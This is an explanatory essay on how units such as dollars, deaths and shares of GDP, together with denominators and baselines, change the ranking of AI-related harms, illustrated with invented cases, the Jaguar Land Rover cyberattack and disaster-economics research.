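# Choosing Units and Baselines When Comparing the Severity of AI Harms

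## Why unlike harms are hard to rank

Criminals can use AI to break into computer systems, and terrorists might use it to help make a pathogen. Its spread could leave an economy producing less than it otherwise would have, and propagandists can use it to mislead voters. AI companies, legislatures and researchers try to judge how bad such harms would be because none of them can guard against everything at once. But they use different measures, including dollars, deaths, shares of a country's output, points on an opinion survey, and the probability of an outcome from which nobody recovers. Anyone who ranks the harms against each other has to convert one measure into another, and the conversion they choose can decide which harm ranks as most severe.

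Severity here means how bad an outcome is if it happens, regardless of how likely it is. A driver who parks on a busy street will probably get a scratched door eventually and will almost certainly not die there, but death is still the far more severe outcome.

### Scenario, likelihood, consequence

The standard way of keeping the two apart comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each set of answers forms a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole list:

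R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

The last entry on the list covers scenarios nobody has thought of. Without the probabilities, the list contains only hazards. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) fills in one line of such a list for a fire or explosion, with a likelihood of 0.01% and consequences of $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems, and embarrassment. Only the first of these four kinds of consequence is expressed in money.

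Many engineers go further and multiply probability by loss. A probability per year times a loss in euros gives a risk in euros per year, as TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* explains. This expected loss is useful, but it can be the same for situations that most people would want to distinguish. A 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 billion both come to $100,000, yet a firm that could absorb the first loss might not survive the second. Kaplan and Garrick thought the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason and preferred "probability *and* consequence".

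### Why a ranking needs a common measure

Suppose a warehouse owner compares two possible fires that are equally likely. One would cost $100,000 and injure two people, and the other would cost $300,000 and injure five. The second is worse, and the owner can see this without deciding how much money an injury counts for. Now suppose the second fire would cost $300,000 and injure nobody. The owner can no longer rank the fires without making that decision. The second fire is worse if an injury counts for less than $100,000, and the first is worse if it counts for more.

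In most comparisons between kinds of AI harm, one harm causes greater financial losses and the other causes more deaths, or only one of them has a figure.

Kaplan and Garrick allowed for this by letting the consequence have several components, such as loss of life and loss of property. Their example is a table for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel a thousand miles, with the number of people exposed along one side and the radiation dose along the other. The chance that at least one person would receive the smallest dose in the table was about 12 in a million. The chance that a thousand or more people would receive a hundred times that dose was about 6 in a million. Such a table usefully keeps the two components separate, but it doesn't rank risks. To rank them, an analyst has to score every amount of damage by how much it matters (economists call this a utility function) and average the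 scores, weighted by probability. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that this makes risks comparable, "but only at the cost of a great loss of information".

Harms are much easier to rank when their consequences are all measured in the same unit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks for the research group SaferAI. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. With invented figures, 50 groups that each make 4 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $2 million of damage per success would be expected to cause 10 successful attacks and $20 million of damage a year. Murray and colleagues use ranges rather than single figures, and they advise against basing decisions on their exact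 numbers yet. But all nine models estimate damage in dollars per year, so a reader can compare them directly. A model that estimated deaths could not be included in that comparison until someone assigned a dollar value to a death.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), risk management standards call for organisations to express different risks on comparable scales, though not necessarily as a single value. It also warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare domains. The paper gives discrimination and human-rights harms as examples of harms that can hardly be quantified, and adds that there is a lack of relevant history for estimating the risk of losing control over an AI system.

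Choosing a measure also involves a judgement about what matters. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people who measure harm by its effect on quality of life may tolerate quite different risks from people who count lives lost. An older article on disputes over risk, *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, says, "Defining risk is thus an exercise in power." One option looks safest or most cost-effective under one definition, and a different definition will probably change the order of the options. That seems right, but some measures are still better than others, since an analyst can leave out something that plainly matters or count it twice.

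### Four kinds of harm and their usual units

*Cyber harm* is damage done through attacks on computer systems. Analysts usually state it in dollars, often dollars per year, but their estimates still disagree widely. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that existing estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime run from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, a roughly thousandfold range. For rare, large attacks, analysts often ask whether the loss would pass some round figure. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, includes a survey on the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage. (A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine.) Cyber harm can also be measured by how many people it affects and for how long. In a July 2026 report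 in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, Matthew van der Merwe sizes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 700 million person-days without power, some ten thousand times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record.

*Biological harm* is disease that someone causes or spreads, deliberately or accidentally, and it is usually measured in deaths. OpenAI's safety framework, as excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), warns that spreading the ability to create a new threat as severe as the most dangerous known pathogens "could cause millions of deaths". The corresponding passage on cyberattacks mentions catastrophe and hacked military or industrial systems but gives no death toll.

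*Economic harm* is lost output and income, commonly measured as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) converts such a percentage into dollars. World GDP fell by about 15% in the first three years of the Great Depression. The paper applies the same fall to 2025 world GDP of $111.3 trillion and gets a loss of about $16.7 trillion. It also cites a figure of $600 trillion for the economic impact of human extinction, a little over five years of world output. With that figure, a table can list an AI system that steals $3 billion (another of the paper's scenarios) and one that kills everyone in the same column, but this leaves open whether the two harms should be compared in dollars.

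*Epistemic harm* is damage to people's ability to form true beliefs and make collective decisions based on them. It has no settled unit. Persuasion experiments tend to report points on an opinion survey. For misinformation, Raman and colleagues sketch a threshold based on an *x*% rise in how many people it reaches and a *y*% level of engagement, but they don't give values for *x* or *y*. Other assessments describe severity in words. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes an "inability to discern facts" in its worst level of damage to truth and trust.

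These categories sort harms by what goes wrong first, but a harm in one category can cause harm in another. A cyberattack that shuts a hospital can kill patients, and an epidemic keeps people away from work.

### Unit, denominator, baseline

A *unit* is the quantity someone uses to state severity. When a pipe bursts in a flat, the landlord may think of a $400 repair bill and the tenant of three days without water, and both are right. If the next burst costs $900 to repair but cuts off the water for only an hour, they will disagree about which burst was worse.

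A *denominator* is the total by which a loss is divided to give a share or a rate. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, take an example from earlier work by Wilson and Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much safer in accidental deaths per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous in accidental deaths per employee, because each miner was producing more coal. Kunreuther and Slovic suggest that a government that needs a certain amount of coal will care about the rate per ton, and a union leader about the rate per worker. The denominator also affects how large a financial loss looks. A loss of $3 billion is a tenth of yearly output in a country with a GDP of $30 billion, but one ten-thousandth in a country with a GDP of $30 trillion.

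A *baseline* is the state of affairs against which someone measures a harm or a risk. If a train due at 8:30 usually arrives at 8:50 and today arrives at 8:40, it is ten minutes late by the timetable but ten minutes earlier than usual. For economic losses, the baseline is often a *counterfactual path*, the course that output would have taken without the event. An economy can therefore grow every year and still suffer a loss, if it would otherwise have grown faster. In their work on risk, Murray and colleagues use cybercrime with little or no use of AI as the baseline and estimate how much AI adds to it.

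### Four invented cases

The four cases below, one for each kind of harm, are invented. They are not forecasts, and their numbers are not evidence about real AI systems. All four take place in the same imaginary country, which has a GDP of $30 trillion and a population of 340 million.

| Invented case | What happens | Deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | An attack on computer systems | 20 | $60 billion |
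| Bio | An outbreak of disease | 40,000 | $20 billion |
| Economic | Output runs 1% below its counterfactual path for five years | None recorded | 1% of output in each of the five years |
| Epistemic | A manipulation campaign, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently ending competitive elections | None recorded | None recorded |

This comparison assumes that the attack, the outbreak, the slump and the campaign have already happened, so it considers only their severity, not their likelihood. The Epistemic case still includes a probability because the worst thing about the campaign is something it might lead to. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the campaign has two possible scenarios. The country keeps competitive elections in 999 cases out of 1,000 and permanently loses them in the remaining one.

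"None recorded" means that nobody has attributed a death or a financial loss to the event, but some may still have occurred. A long period of lower output may well shorten some lives without appearing on any death certificate, and a campaign that misleads millions of people may cost some of them money.

The order of the four cases depends on the measure.

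## What a dollar of loss counts

In dollars, the Cyber case ($60 billion) looks three times as severe as the Bio case ($20 billion). That comparison works only if both figures cover the same kinds of loss, and published estimates of disaster costs often don't. After a hurricane, journalists, insurers and international institutions publish cost estimates that can differ widely. In the World Bank working paper *The Economics of Natural Disasters*, Hallegatte and Przyluski (2010) attribute some of this to differences in method, but they think the main problem is that publishers rarely say what their estimates are for. An insurer needs to know about damage to insured buildings and short interruptions to business. A family also cares about its income, its health and whether everyone survived. A government deciding whether to build a sea wall needs the broadest estimate it can get.

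### Direct and indirect loss

Suppose a storm sinks the only ferry to a small island while nobody is aboard. The *direct loss* is the damage the storm itself causes, in this case the sunken ferry. Economists usually value a destroyed asset at its *replacement cost*, the price of buying or building another. If a similar ferry costs $2 million, the direct loss is $2 million. If people had drowned, their deaths would also have been part of the direct loss, but a life has no market price, and economists who estimate its value by other means rarely agree.

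The *indirect loss* is the output and income that people lose because of the damage. The ferry operator loses fares, and the island's hotels lose guests. Specialists disagree about where direct loss ends and indirect loss begins. Some treat interrupted business as direct, some as indirect, and others give it a category of its own. An analyst who adds one study's direct loss to another study's indirect loss can therefore count the interruption twice or miss it. In their post-disaster assessments with the UN and the World Bank, governments call destroyed assets "damage" and the change in what people produce, earn and spend "loss".

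The size of the indirect loss depends on whose losses the analyst includes. Suppose the island's hotels lose $500,000 of income in the year it takes to get a new ferry, while hotels on the next island earn an extra $400,000. The loss is $500,000 for the first island and $100,000 for the country as a whole, and both figures are correct.

The loss also depends on how long repairs take. Hallegatte and Przyluski compare losing a home for a day with losing it for a year. The cost of rebuilding is the same, but in the second case the family also loses a year of housing. The speed of repairs often depends on money, but sometimes on the supply of skilled labour. After a chemical explosion in Toulouse in 2001, a shortage of glaziers slowed the work and raised its cost, even though glaziers came from all over France. A storm that destroys many houses at once also raises rents, so valuing the lost housing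 at pre-storm rents understates the loss.

The new ferry counts as a loss even though a shipyard gets paid to build it and that work is part of the country's output. The work only replaces what the storm destroyed. Without the storm, the country would still have the old ferry, and the same welders and steel could have produced something else. Hallegatte and Przyluski therefore define the economic cost of a disaster as the consumption that people forgo. They estimate it by adding the output the economy fails to produce to the output it has to use for rebuilding.

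Idle workers and machines can lower the cost. When Hurricane Andrew hit south Florida in 1992, only half of the construction workers there had jobs, so many were free to rebuild. The new ferry may also be better than the old one. Hallegatte and Przyluski doubt that such upgrades help much in practice, since businesses in a hurry to reopen tend to replace what they lost with the same thing.

### Stocks, flows and double counting

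The ferry is a *stock*, something that exists at a given moment, and its earnings are a *flow*, an amount per year. It's easy to make a mistake when adding them. Suppose the operator earns $120,000 a year after paying for crew, fuel and upkeep, and could keep the ferry running indefinitely. At an interest rate of 5%, those future earnings are worth $120,000 ÷ 0.05 = $2.4 million today, because $2.4 million in the bank would earn the same amount every year.

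After the storm, the operator can pay immediately for a new ferry that takes a year to arrive, or she can give up the business.

| | She buys a new ferry | She gives up the business |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a new ferry | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Lost earnings | $120,000 (one year) | $2,400,000 (all future years, valued today) |
| Total loss | $2,120,000 | $2,400,000 |

The operator can't lose both the $2 million that a new ferry costs and the full $2.4 million of future earnings, so an analyst who adds them to get $4.4 million overstates her loss. She loses all of those earnings only if she never buys a new ferry, because buying one restores her earnings after a year.

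In an ideal market, an asset's value would equal the value of all the output it produces. If ferries earned more than they cost, investors would keep buying them until competition brought the earnings down. Adding the value of a lost asset to the value of all its lost output would then give exactly twice the asset's value, as Hallegatte and Przyluski note.

This rule often fails for real assets, especially public ones. The Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland closed for a month after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. No market brings the bridge's value into line with its cost, so the price of rebuilding it is a poor measure of the business the region lost during the closure. A back road that duplicates a better one may be worth less than it costs to repair. An analyst therefore has to estimate the output lost until repairs are finished separately from the repair bill.

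### Ransoms, downtime and share prices

A cyberattack is often like the closed bridge, since the damage to equipment may be small compared with the lost output. Estimates of its cost also tend to include items that have no obvious counterpart in a flood. Suppose attackers shut down a company's factory for two weeks. The company loses $40 million of output, after subtracting the cost of the materials it didn't use. It spends $5 million restoring its computers and pays the attackers a $10 million ransom. Its shares lose $55 million in value.

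The $40 million is a real loss, because the factory failed to make things that people wanted. The $5 million is also a real loss, because the engineers could have spent their time on something else. The ransom is a *transfer*, because paying it moves $10 million from the company to the attackers without destroying anything or reducing what gets produced.

A ransom paid to a gang abroad still leaves the victim's country poorer, and the gang can spend it on further attacks. Most people would also deny that a criminal's gain makes up for the victim's loss. So it makes sense to report ransoms, but on a separate line from lost output.

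The fall in the share price is a *revaluation*. A share is a claim on future profits, and investors now expect the company to be $55 million worse off, the total of the downtime, the repairs and the ransom. Adding the fall to those costs counts the same loss twice, as in the ferry example. The sum is $110 million, but the company has lost $55 million and society as a whole about $45 million. In practice, share prices move for many other reasons, and some of a fall may reflect customers the company will lose to a rival.

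Such mistakes can change a ranking. If $45 billion of the Cyber case's $60 billion were a fall in share prices, the remaining $15 billion would be less than the Bio case's $20 billion. Both figures in these invented cases include only real losses, each counted once.

### The attack on Jaguar Land Rover

In late August 2025 a cyberattack hit the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which shut down its computer systems and stopped making cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit group that grades cyber incidents in the UK, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It said the attack appeared to be the most economically damaging cyber event the UK had suffered.

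The company's own figures are much lower. JLR (2025) recorded £196 million of cyber-related costs for July to September among its exceptional items, the unusual costs that a company reports separately. JLR (2026) recorded another £64 million for October to December. The total of £260 million is about a seventh of the Centre's estimate.

Lost output explains most of the gap. JLR said that its £196 million did not include lost sales or increased engineering costs, according to the news site DIGIT. The Centre counted lost production at both JLR and its suppliers, and attributed the vast majority of the £1.9 billion to that lost production. It put JLR's loss at £108 million for each week its UK factories were idle. Five weeks at that rate come to £540 million, more than twice the total in JLR's accounts. The Centre put the cost of responding to the attack and rebuilding the computer systems at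 only £50 million to £150 million, according to CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn*.

Even the cost of a single day without production depends on what is counted. In Autocar's *Cyber attack could be costing JLR £5 million a day*, the economist David Bailey estimated that JLR was losing up to £5 million a day in profit and about £72 million a day in revenue. A stopped factory costs its owner less than the lost revenue, because a company that makes no cars doesn't have to buy steel for them, but more than the lost profit, because it still has to pay rent and most salaries.

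Safe Security's *Jaguar Land Rover Attack Costs Could Surpass $1.5 Billion*, a breakdown by a seller of cyber-risk software, roughly estimates the amount in between. It infers from JLR's accounts that an average day brings in £79 million, of which £46 million goes on raw materials and £13 million on other costs that vary with production. JLR saves both amounts when production stops for a day, so it ends up £20 million worse off than on a normal day, four times the lost profit. The Centre also counted lost profit plus fixed costs in its weekly figure of £108 million. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reports that other analysts estimated £50 million a week, and the Centre's approach probably explains much of the difference.

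JLR's suppliers lost revenue on the materials that JLR didn't buy. Adding that to JLR's own lost revenue would count the same parts twice, once as parts and once as pieces of a car. The Centre avoided this by counting only lost profit and fixed costs at each firm in the chain.

The Centre's estimate still looks somewhat high, because JLR recovered faster than expected. The Centre finished its modelling in October and assumed that production would rise in a straight line from 8 October to full output in early January. If production started from zero, that gradual recovery would cost JLR nearly £700 million on top of the losses from the five-week standstill. Production was back to normal by mid-November, so the same calculation gives about £300 million. The suppliers' losses would be smaller too. However, JLR said it needed more time after that to get the cars to dealers around the world.

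The original figure is still quoted, although the forecast behind it is out of date. In June 2026 it appeared, converted into dollars, in the headline of The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026). InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report, puts the damage at about $2.5 billion for the British economy and about $350 million for JLR itself. The smaller figure is roughly £260 million in dollars, so it probably leaves out JLR's lost production while the larger one includes it. Other firms almost certainly did not bear the six-sevenths of the damage that comparing the two figures would suggest.

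Other large numbers connected with the attack are even worse measures of its cost. JLR's yearly profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, but JLR (2026) also blamed US tariffs, a difficult market in China and the planned end of its old Jaguar models. The right comparison is with what JLR would have earned that year without the attack. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, recorded a 28.6% fall in motor vehicle manufacturing in September 2025, but restructuring at commercial vehicle factories contributed to the fall. The government also guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, but taxpayers would pay only if JLR drew on the loan and failed to repay it, and it hadn't drawn on it by the end of March 2026.

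What a loss figure counts also affects estimates of AI risk. The models by Murray and colleagues multiply the number of successful attacks by the damage from each one. An analyst who based the damage on the JLR attack would estimate a risk seven times higher with the Centre's figure than with JLR's, even with the same assumptions about AI.

### Well-being losses

The Centre also reported that some of JLR's suppliers had cut pay or laid off staff. A worker who loses £1,000 of wages may fall behind on the rent, while a wealthy shareholder may not notice losing the same amount. Both losses count equally in estimates of direct and indirect loss. Economists who think this omits something important estimate a *well-being loss*, which gives a loss more weight the more it lowers the welfare of the person who bears it.

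The World Bank report *Unbreakable* (Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two flood defences that cost about the same. One would prevent $10 million of damage a year in a wealthy part of a capital city, and the other would prevent $5 million a year in poorer districts of a smaller city. A standard analysis would favour the first, but the second may do more for people's well-being.

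Whether it does depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses its importance as people get richer. Economists often describe this with a weight

w = (c̄ / c)^η

where c is what a person consumes in a year, c̄ is the national average, and η (eta) sets how steeply the weight falls as consumption rises. If η is 0, every dollar counts the same. If η is 1, a dollar lost by someone who consumes half the average counts as two dollars. Suppose the people in the wealthy area consume twice the national average and those in the poorer districts half of it. As long as each person's loss is small, the two projects compare as follows:

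| η | Wealthy area: $10 million of damage prevented | Poorer districts: $5 million of damage prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $5 million |
| 0.5 | $7.1 million | $7.1 million |
| 1 | $5 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $2.5 million | $20 million |

The order changes at η = 0.5. The order of the invented cases can change too. If the people who bear the Cyber losses consume twice the average and those who bear the Bio losses consume half of it, then with η = 1 the $60 billion Cyber loss counts as $30 billion and the $20 billion Bio loss counts as $40 billion, which makes Bio more severe even without counting its 40,000 deaths.

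Using a simple model of 117 countries, Hallegatte and colleagues estimated that floods, windstorms, earthquakes and tsunamis reduce well-being by as much as a $520 billion fall in yearly consumption would, which is 60% more than the asset losses. *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, 2025) covers 132 countries and gives a higher estimate. It finds that each dollar of asset loss reduces well-being on average by as much as a $2 drop in consumption spread uniformly over the country. The two studies differ in method and coverage, so the higher figure doesn't mean disasters have become worse.

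The newer study, by Middelanis and colleagues, uses microsimulation, which models households one by one instead of working only with national totals. They estimate how the damage affects each household's income, given how much money it has at hand and how long it needs to recover. They then calculate how much the drop in consumption lowers well-being at that household's level of income, add up the results, and convert the total back into dollars. In their results, the poorest fifth of each country's people bear 9% of the asset losses but 33% of the well-being losses. A dollar of damage to someone in that group therefore reduces well-being about five times as much as a dollar of damage to someone outside it ((33 ÷ 9) ÷ (67 ÷ 91) ≈ 5).

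The main objection to weighting by income is that a government can help poor people more cheaply in other ways. It could protect the wealthy area, tax away $6 million of the $10 million that area saves each year, and give the money to the poorer districts. Those districts would then get more than the $5 million their own flood defence would save them, and the wealthy area would still be $4 million ahead. On this view, analysts should look for the largest total gain in unweighted dollars and leave fairness to taxes and benefits. Critics also argue that measurement cannot settle the value of η, so whoever chooses it can determine the ranking.

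The first part of the objection is convincing only if somebody makes the payment, which often doesn't happen after disasters. Hallegatte and colleagues cite a study of the 2011 floods and landslides in Nepal in which only 6% of the very poor sought government support, compared with almost 90% of the well-off. The worry about η is harder to answer, but it also applies to unweighted dollars, because adding them up amounts to setting η at 0. Part of the extra loss among poor households doesn't depend on η. A family without savings has to cut its spending further after the same damage, and an analyst can measure that without deciding whose dollar matters more.

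## Percentages of GDP: whose, for how long, against what path

Dividing a loss by GDP shows how large it is for the economy that suffers it, but the analyst has to choose which economy that is. The table below divides the Cyber case's $60 billion loss by the annual GDP of four places. The city and the small country are invented. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives US GDP as about $33 trillion, and the 2025 world figure comes from *The Loss of Control Playbook*.

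| Place | Yearly output | $60 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| A small country | $50 billion | 120% |
| A large city | $600 billion | 10% |
| The United States | $33 trillion | 0.18% |
| The world | $111.3 trillion | 0.05% |

A share can exceed 100% because a disaster can destroy buildings and machines that took decades to pay for.

Ranking harms by dollars gives more weight to rich places, as in the example of the two flood defences, while ranking by share of GDP gives more weight to small economies. For an island with 100,000 people and a GDP of $1 billion, a $100 million loss is a tenth of output. By this measure, the island's loss is worse than a $3 trillion loss in the United States, which is about 9% of US GDP and affects 340 million people.

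Rankings based on real estimates can change in the same way. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated how much output countries might lose over five years. In the worst published scenario, the United States would lose $19.9 trillion, China $19.2 trillion and the UK $3.5 trillion. As shares of each country's five-year output, these losses were 13.6%, 16.5% and 16.8%, which reverses the order.

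Death tolls need a denominator too. *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* (Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues, 2010) reports that the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed almost 2,000 people per million in Sri Lanka and 772 per million in Indonesia. But Indonesia had more than ten times as many people, so roughly four times as many died there.

A sensible denominator is the output of whoever has to cover the loss. If a city is damaged, that means national GDP if the national government will pay for repairs, and the city's own output if it won't. An analyst who compares several harms should use the same denominator for all of them. The Cyber loss is three times the Bio loss in dollars, but it would look about 150 times as large if Cyber were given as 10% of a city's output and Bio as 0.07% of the country's.

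### Dollar lines that drift

Some disaster counts and severity thresholds use a fixed line such as $1 billion. Such a line gets easier to cross over time, partly because prices rise and partly because there is more to destroy. In the third quarter of 2026, the prices of what Americans bought rose at an annual rate of 2.7%, and GDP in current dollars grew at 6.2%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If both rates continued, prices would double in 26 years and current-dollar GDP in under 12, so a $1 billion line written into law today would be half as high relative to the economy by about 2038. One quarter is a poor guide to the next decade, but even at slower rates a fixed line would fall substantially relative to the economy within a working lifetime.

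Economists correct for this by *normalising* past losses, which means estimating what an old disaster would cost if it happened today. A common method is

normalised loss = original loss × growth in prices × growth in population × growth in real wealth per person

where each growth term is today's level divided by the level at the time. Suppose a storm once did $400 million of damage. Since then prices have doubled, twice as many people live in its path, and each of them owns 25% more. Correcting for inflation alone gives $800 million, which is below a $1 billion line. Normalising gives $400 million × 2 × 2 × 1.25 = $2 billion.

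The difference caused a long dispute in the United States. In the late 1990s the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began publishing a count of weather disasters that each cost more than $1 billion. In 2011, after critics called the count misleading, NOAA started correcting it for inflation, but not for growth in population or wealth. President Biden cited the count in 2023 to say that such disasters now happened about every three weeks, compared with every four months in the 1980s.

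Pielke (2024) argued in *Scientific integrity and U.S. “Billion Dollar Disasters”* that growth in population and wealth explains the rise in billion-dollar disasters. NOAA put the cost of 1992's Hurricane Andrew at $58.9 billion in 2023 prices. An estimate normalised for that growth is $119.9 billion, and the reinsurer Swiss Re separately estimated that a repeat of the storm would cost $120 billion. Adam Smith, the NOAA scientist who runs the dataset, had written with a colleague that the upward trend becomes much weaker after normalising. NOAA told the journalist Revkin that it was considering a reply in the same journal.

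Pielke also calculated that the average loss per disaster on NOAA's list, as a share of GDP, has fallen by about 80% since 1980. *Roger Pielke Jr.’s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters* (Fix, 2025) opens its rebuttal with that figure, which is indeed weak evidence because the list has a fixed billion-dollar cut-off.

Suppose an economy grows from $5 trillion to $15 trillion after inflation, and every year it has one disaster that costs 0.01% of GDP and one that costs 0.05%. At first these cost $0.5 billion and $2.5 billion, so only the larger one is on the list. Later they cost $1.5 billion and $7.5 billion, so both are. The count has doubled, which makes disasters look more frequent. The average loss per listed disaster has dropped from 0.05% of GDP to 0.03%, which makes them look milder. But the number of disasters each year and their cost as a share of GDP have stayed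 the same.

Pielke accepts that a growing number of small disasters on the list probably explains part of the 80%. His better evidence is that total weather losses did not increase as a share of GDP between 1990 and 2019. That doesn't settle whether the weather got worse, since sturdier buildings may have offset stronger storms. Pielke himself recommends using climate data to detect changes in the climate.

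A count of billion-dollar cyberattacks would have the same problem. As businesses move more work onto computers, each outage stops more output, so the count could rise even if attackers became no more capable.

### Yearly falls, slumps and cumulative gaps

A percentage of GDP also depends on the period it covers. In the invented slump below, output was $100 billion in the year before it began and would otherwise have grown by 2% a year. Amounts are in billions of dollars and rounded.

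| Year | Output without the slump | Actual output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 97.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 104.0 | 95.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 106.1 | 98.0 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 108.2 | 102.0 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 110.4 | 106.0 | 4.4 |
| Total | 530.8 | 498.0 | 32.8 |

A journalist could truthfully describe this slump with any of four percentages. Output falls by 3% in the first year, and by 5% from its peak of $100 billion to its trough (lowest point) of $95 billion. The cumulative gap of $32.8 billion is 6.2% of the output expected over the five years, or 33% of the output in the year before the slump.

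Economic historians often measure the fall from peak to trough, because they can take it from GDP records without estimating what would have happened otherwise. In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) defined an economic disaster as a fall of at least 10% in GDP or consumer spending per person. They found 152 falls in GDP of this size across 36 countries. The falls averaged 21–22% and took about three and a half years, and a country had roughly a 3.5% chance of entering one each year. An earlier study by Barro used a cut-off of 15% and found 60 disasters in 35 countries, or a chance of 1.7% a year. Barro and Ursúa had also improved the data, so the lower cut-off may not explain the whole increase.

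It also matters whether the analyst measures output or consumption. In France, GDP per person fell by 41% between 1939 and 1944, while consumer spending per person fell by 58% between 1938 and 1945, according to NBER's *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870*, a summary of the same research. In the UK, GDP, which includes military production, rose during both world wars while consumer spending fell sharply.

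The main weakness of peak-to-trough figures is that they don't measure how long a slump lasts. *Recovery from economic disasters* uses Barro and Ursúa's 10% definition and finds that output losses stay above 20% for as long as twenty years on average and take more than fifty years to disappear. Losing 20% of output for twenty years adds up to four years of output, far more than the average peak-to-trough fall would suggest.

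A peak-to-trough figure can also leave out a loss entirely. In the Economic case, output runs 1% below its counterfactual path for five years. If that path rises by 2% a year, output still grows by about 1% in the first year and 2% in each later year. Output never falls, so the peak-to-trough loss is zero. But the gap is about $300 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over five years even without counting growth, which is 25 times the Cyber loss. Of the three cases with a recorded cost, the Economic case is therefore the least severe by peak-to-trough loss and by far the most severe by total shortfall from the counterfactual path.

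The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies uses a cumulative measure that it calls *GDP@Risk*. Cambridge Judge Business School defines this as the output lost over the five years after an event, compared with what people would have expected without the event:

GDP@Risk = (Y*₁ − Y₁) + (Y*₂ − Y₂) + … + (Y*₅ − Y₅)

Y* is output on the counterfactual path, Y is output after the event, and the small numbers are years. The Centre designed the measure to compare different kinds of threat. Claims Journal (2023) reports that the Centre and the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a cyberattack on a major payments system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years. The Centre's figure for a pandemic is $13.6 trillion, nearly four times as much, according to Araullo's *Human pandemic could slash global GDP by up to 6.4%*. This comparison is fairer than most because both figures cover the same period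 and the same kind of loss. However, the measure counts deaths only through the output they reduce, so it leaves out most of what people fear about a pandemic.

The pandemic scenario's headline figure of 6.4% is a share of five years of world output, and it describes the worst version of the scenario, in which the world loses $41.7 trillion. A reader who took it for a fall in one year's GDP would put the loss at about $7 trillion, a sixth of the scenario's estimate.

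Cumulative figures also tend to be much larger than estimates of the immediate damage. Kelly, Leverett and colleagues (2016) modelled a cyberattack that cuts power in the UK in *Integrated infrastructure*. They estimated losses to the affected sectors at £11.6 billion to £85.5 billion, but put GDP@Risk, the cumulative loss to the whole economy, at £49 billion to £442 billion. Comparing the larger range with another attack's immediate losses would overstate the blackout's relative severity by a factor of four or five.

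GDP@Risk doesn't always measure severity, either. In the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cambridge Global Risk Index 2017* (2016), it is an expected loss. It adds up the losses from 22 kinds of shock to 300 cities, weighted by probability, and comes to 1.48% of annual output. Comparing that with the pandemic's 6.4% would mix up an event's severity with its likelihood.

### Estimating the path that didn't happen

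Nobody can observe the path GDP would have taken without the event. The simplest way to estimate it is to extend the earlier trend, but the estimate will be wrong if growth was about to change anyway. Cavallo and colleagues found that this method would have overstated the losses from the deadliest disasters in their study.

They used a method called *synthetic control*, which matched each country that suffered a disaster with a weighted average of unaffected countries. They chose the weights so that this average closely followed the country's path before the disaster. The weights couldn't be negative and had to add up to 1. Suppose that, before an earthquake, income per person in country A moved like a mix of 60% country B and 40% country C. All three start at 100. Ten years later B is at 120 and C at 110, so the estimated path for A is 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 110 = 116. If A's actual income is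 108, the earthquake has cost it 8, or about 7%.

The method assumes that the mixture would have kept tracking A if there had been no earthquake. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, Cavallo and colleagues also calculated the gap for each unaffected country as if a disaster had struck it.

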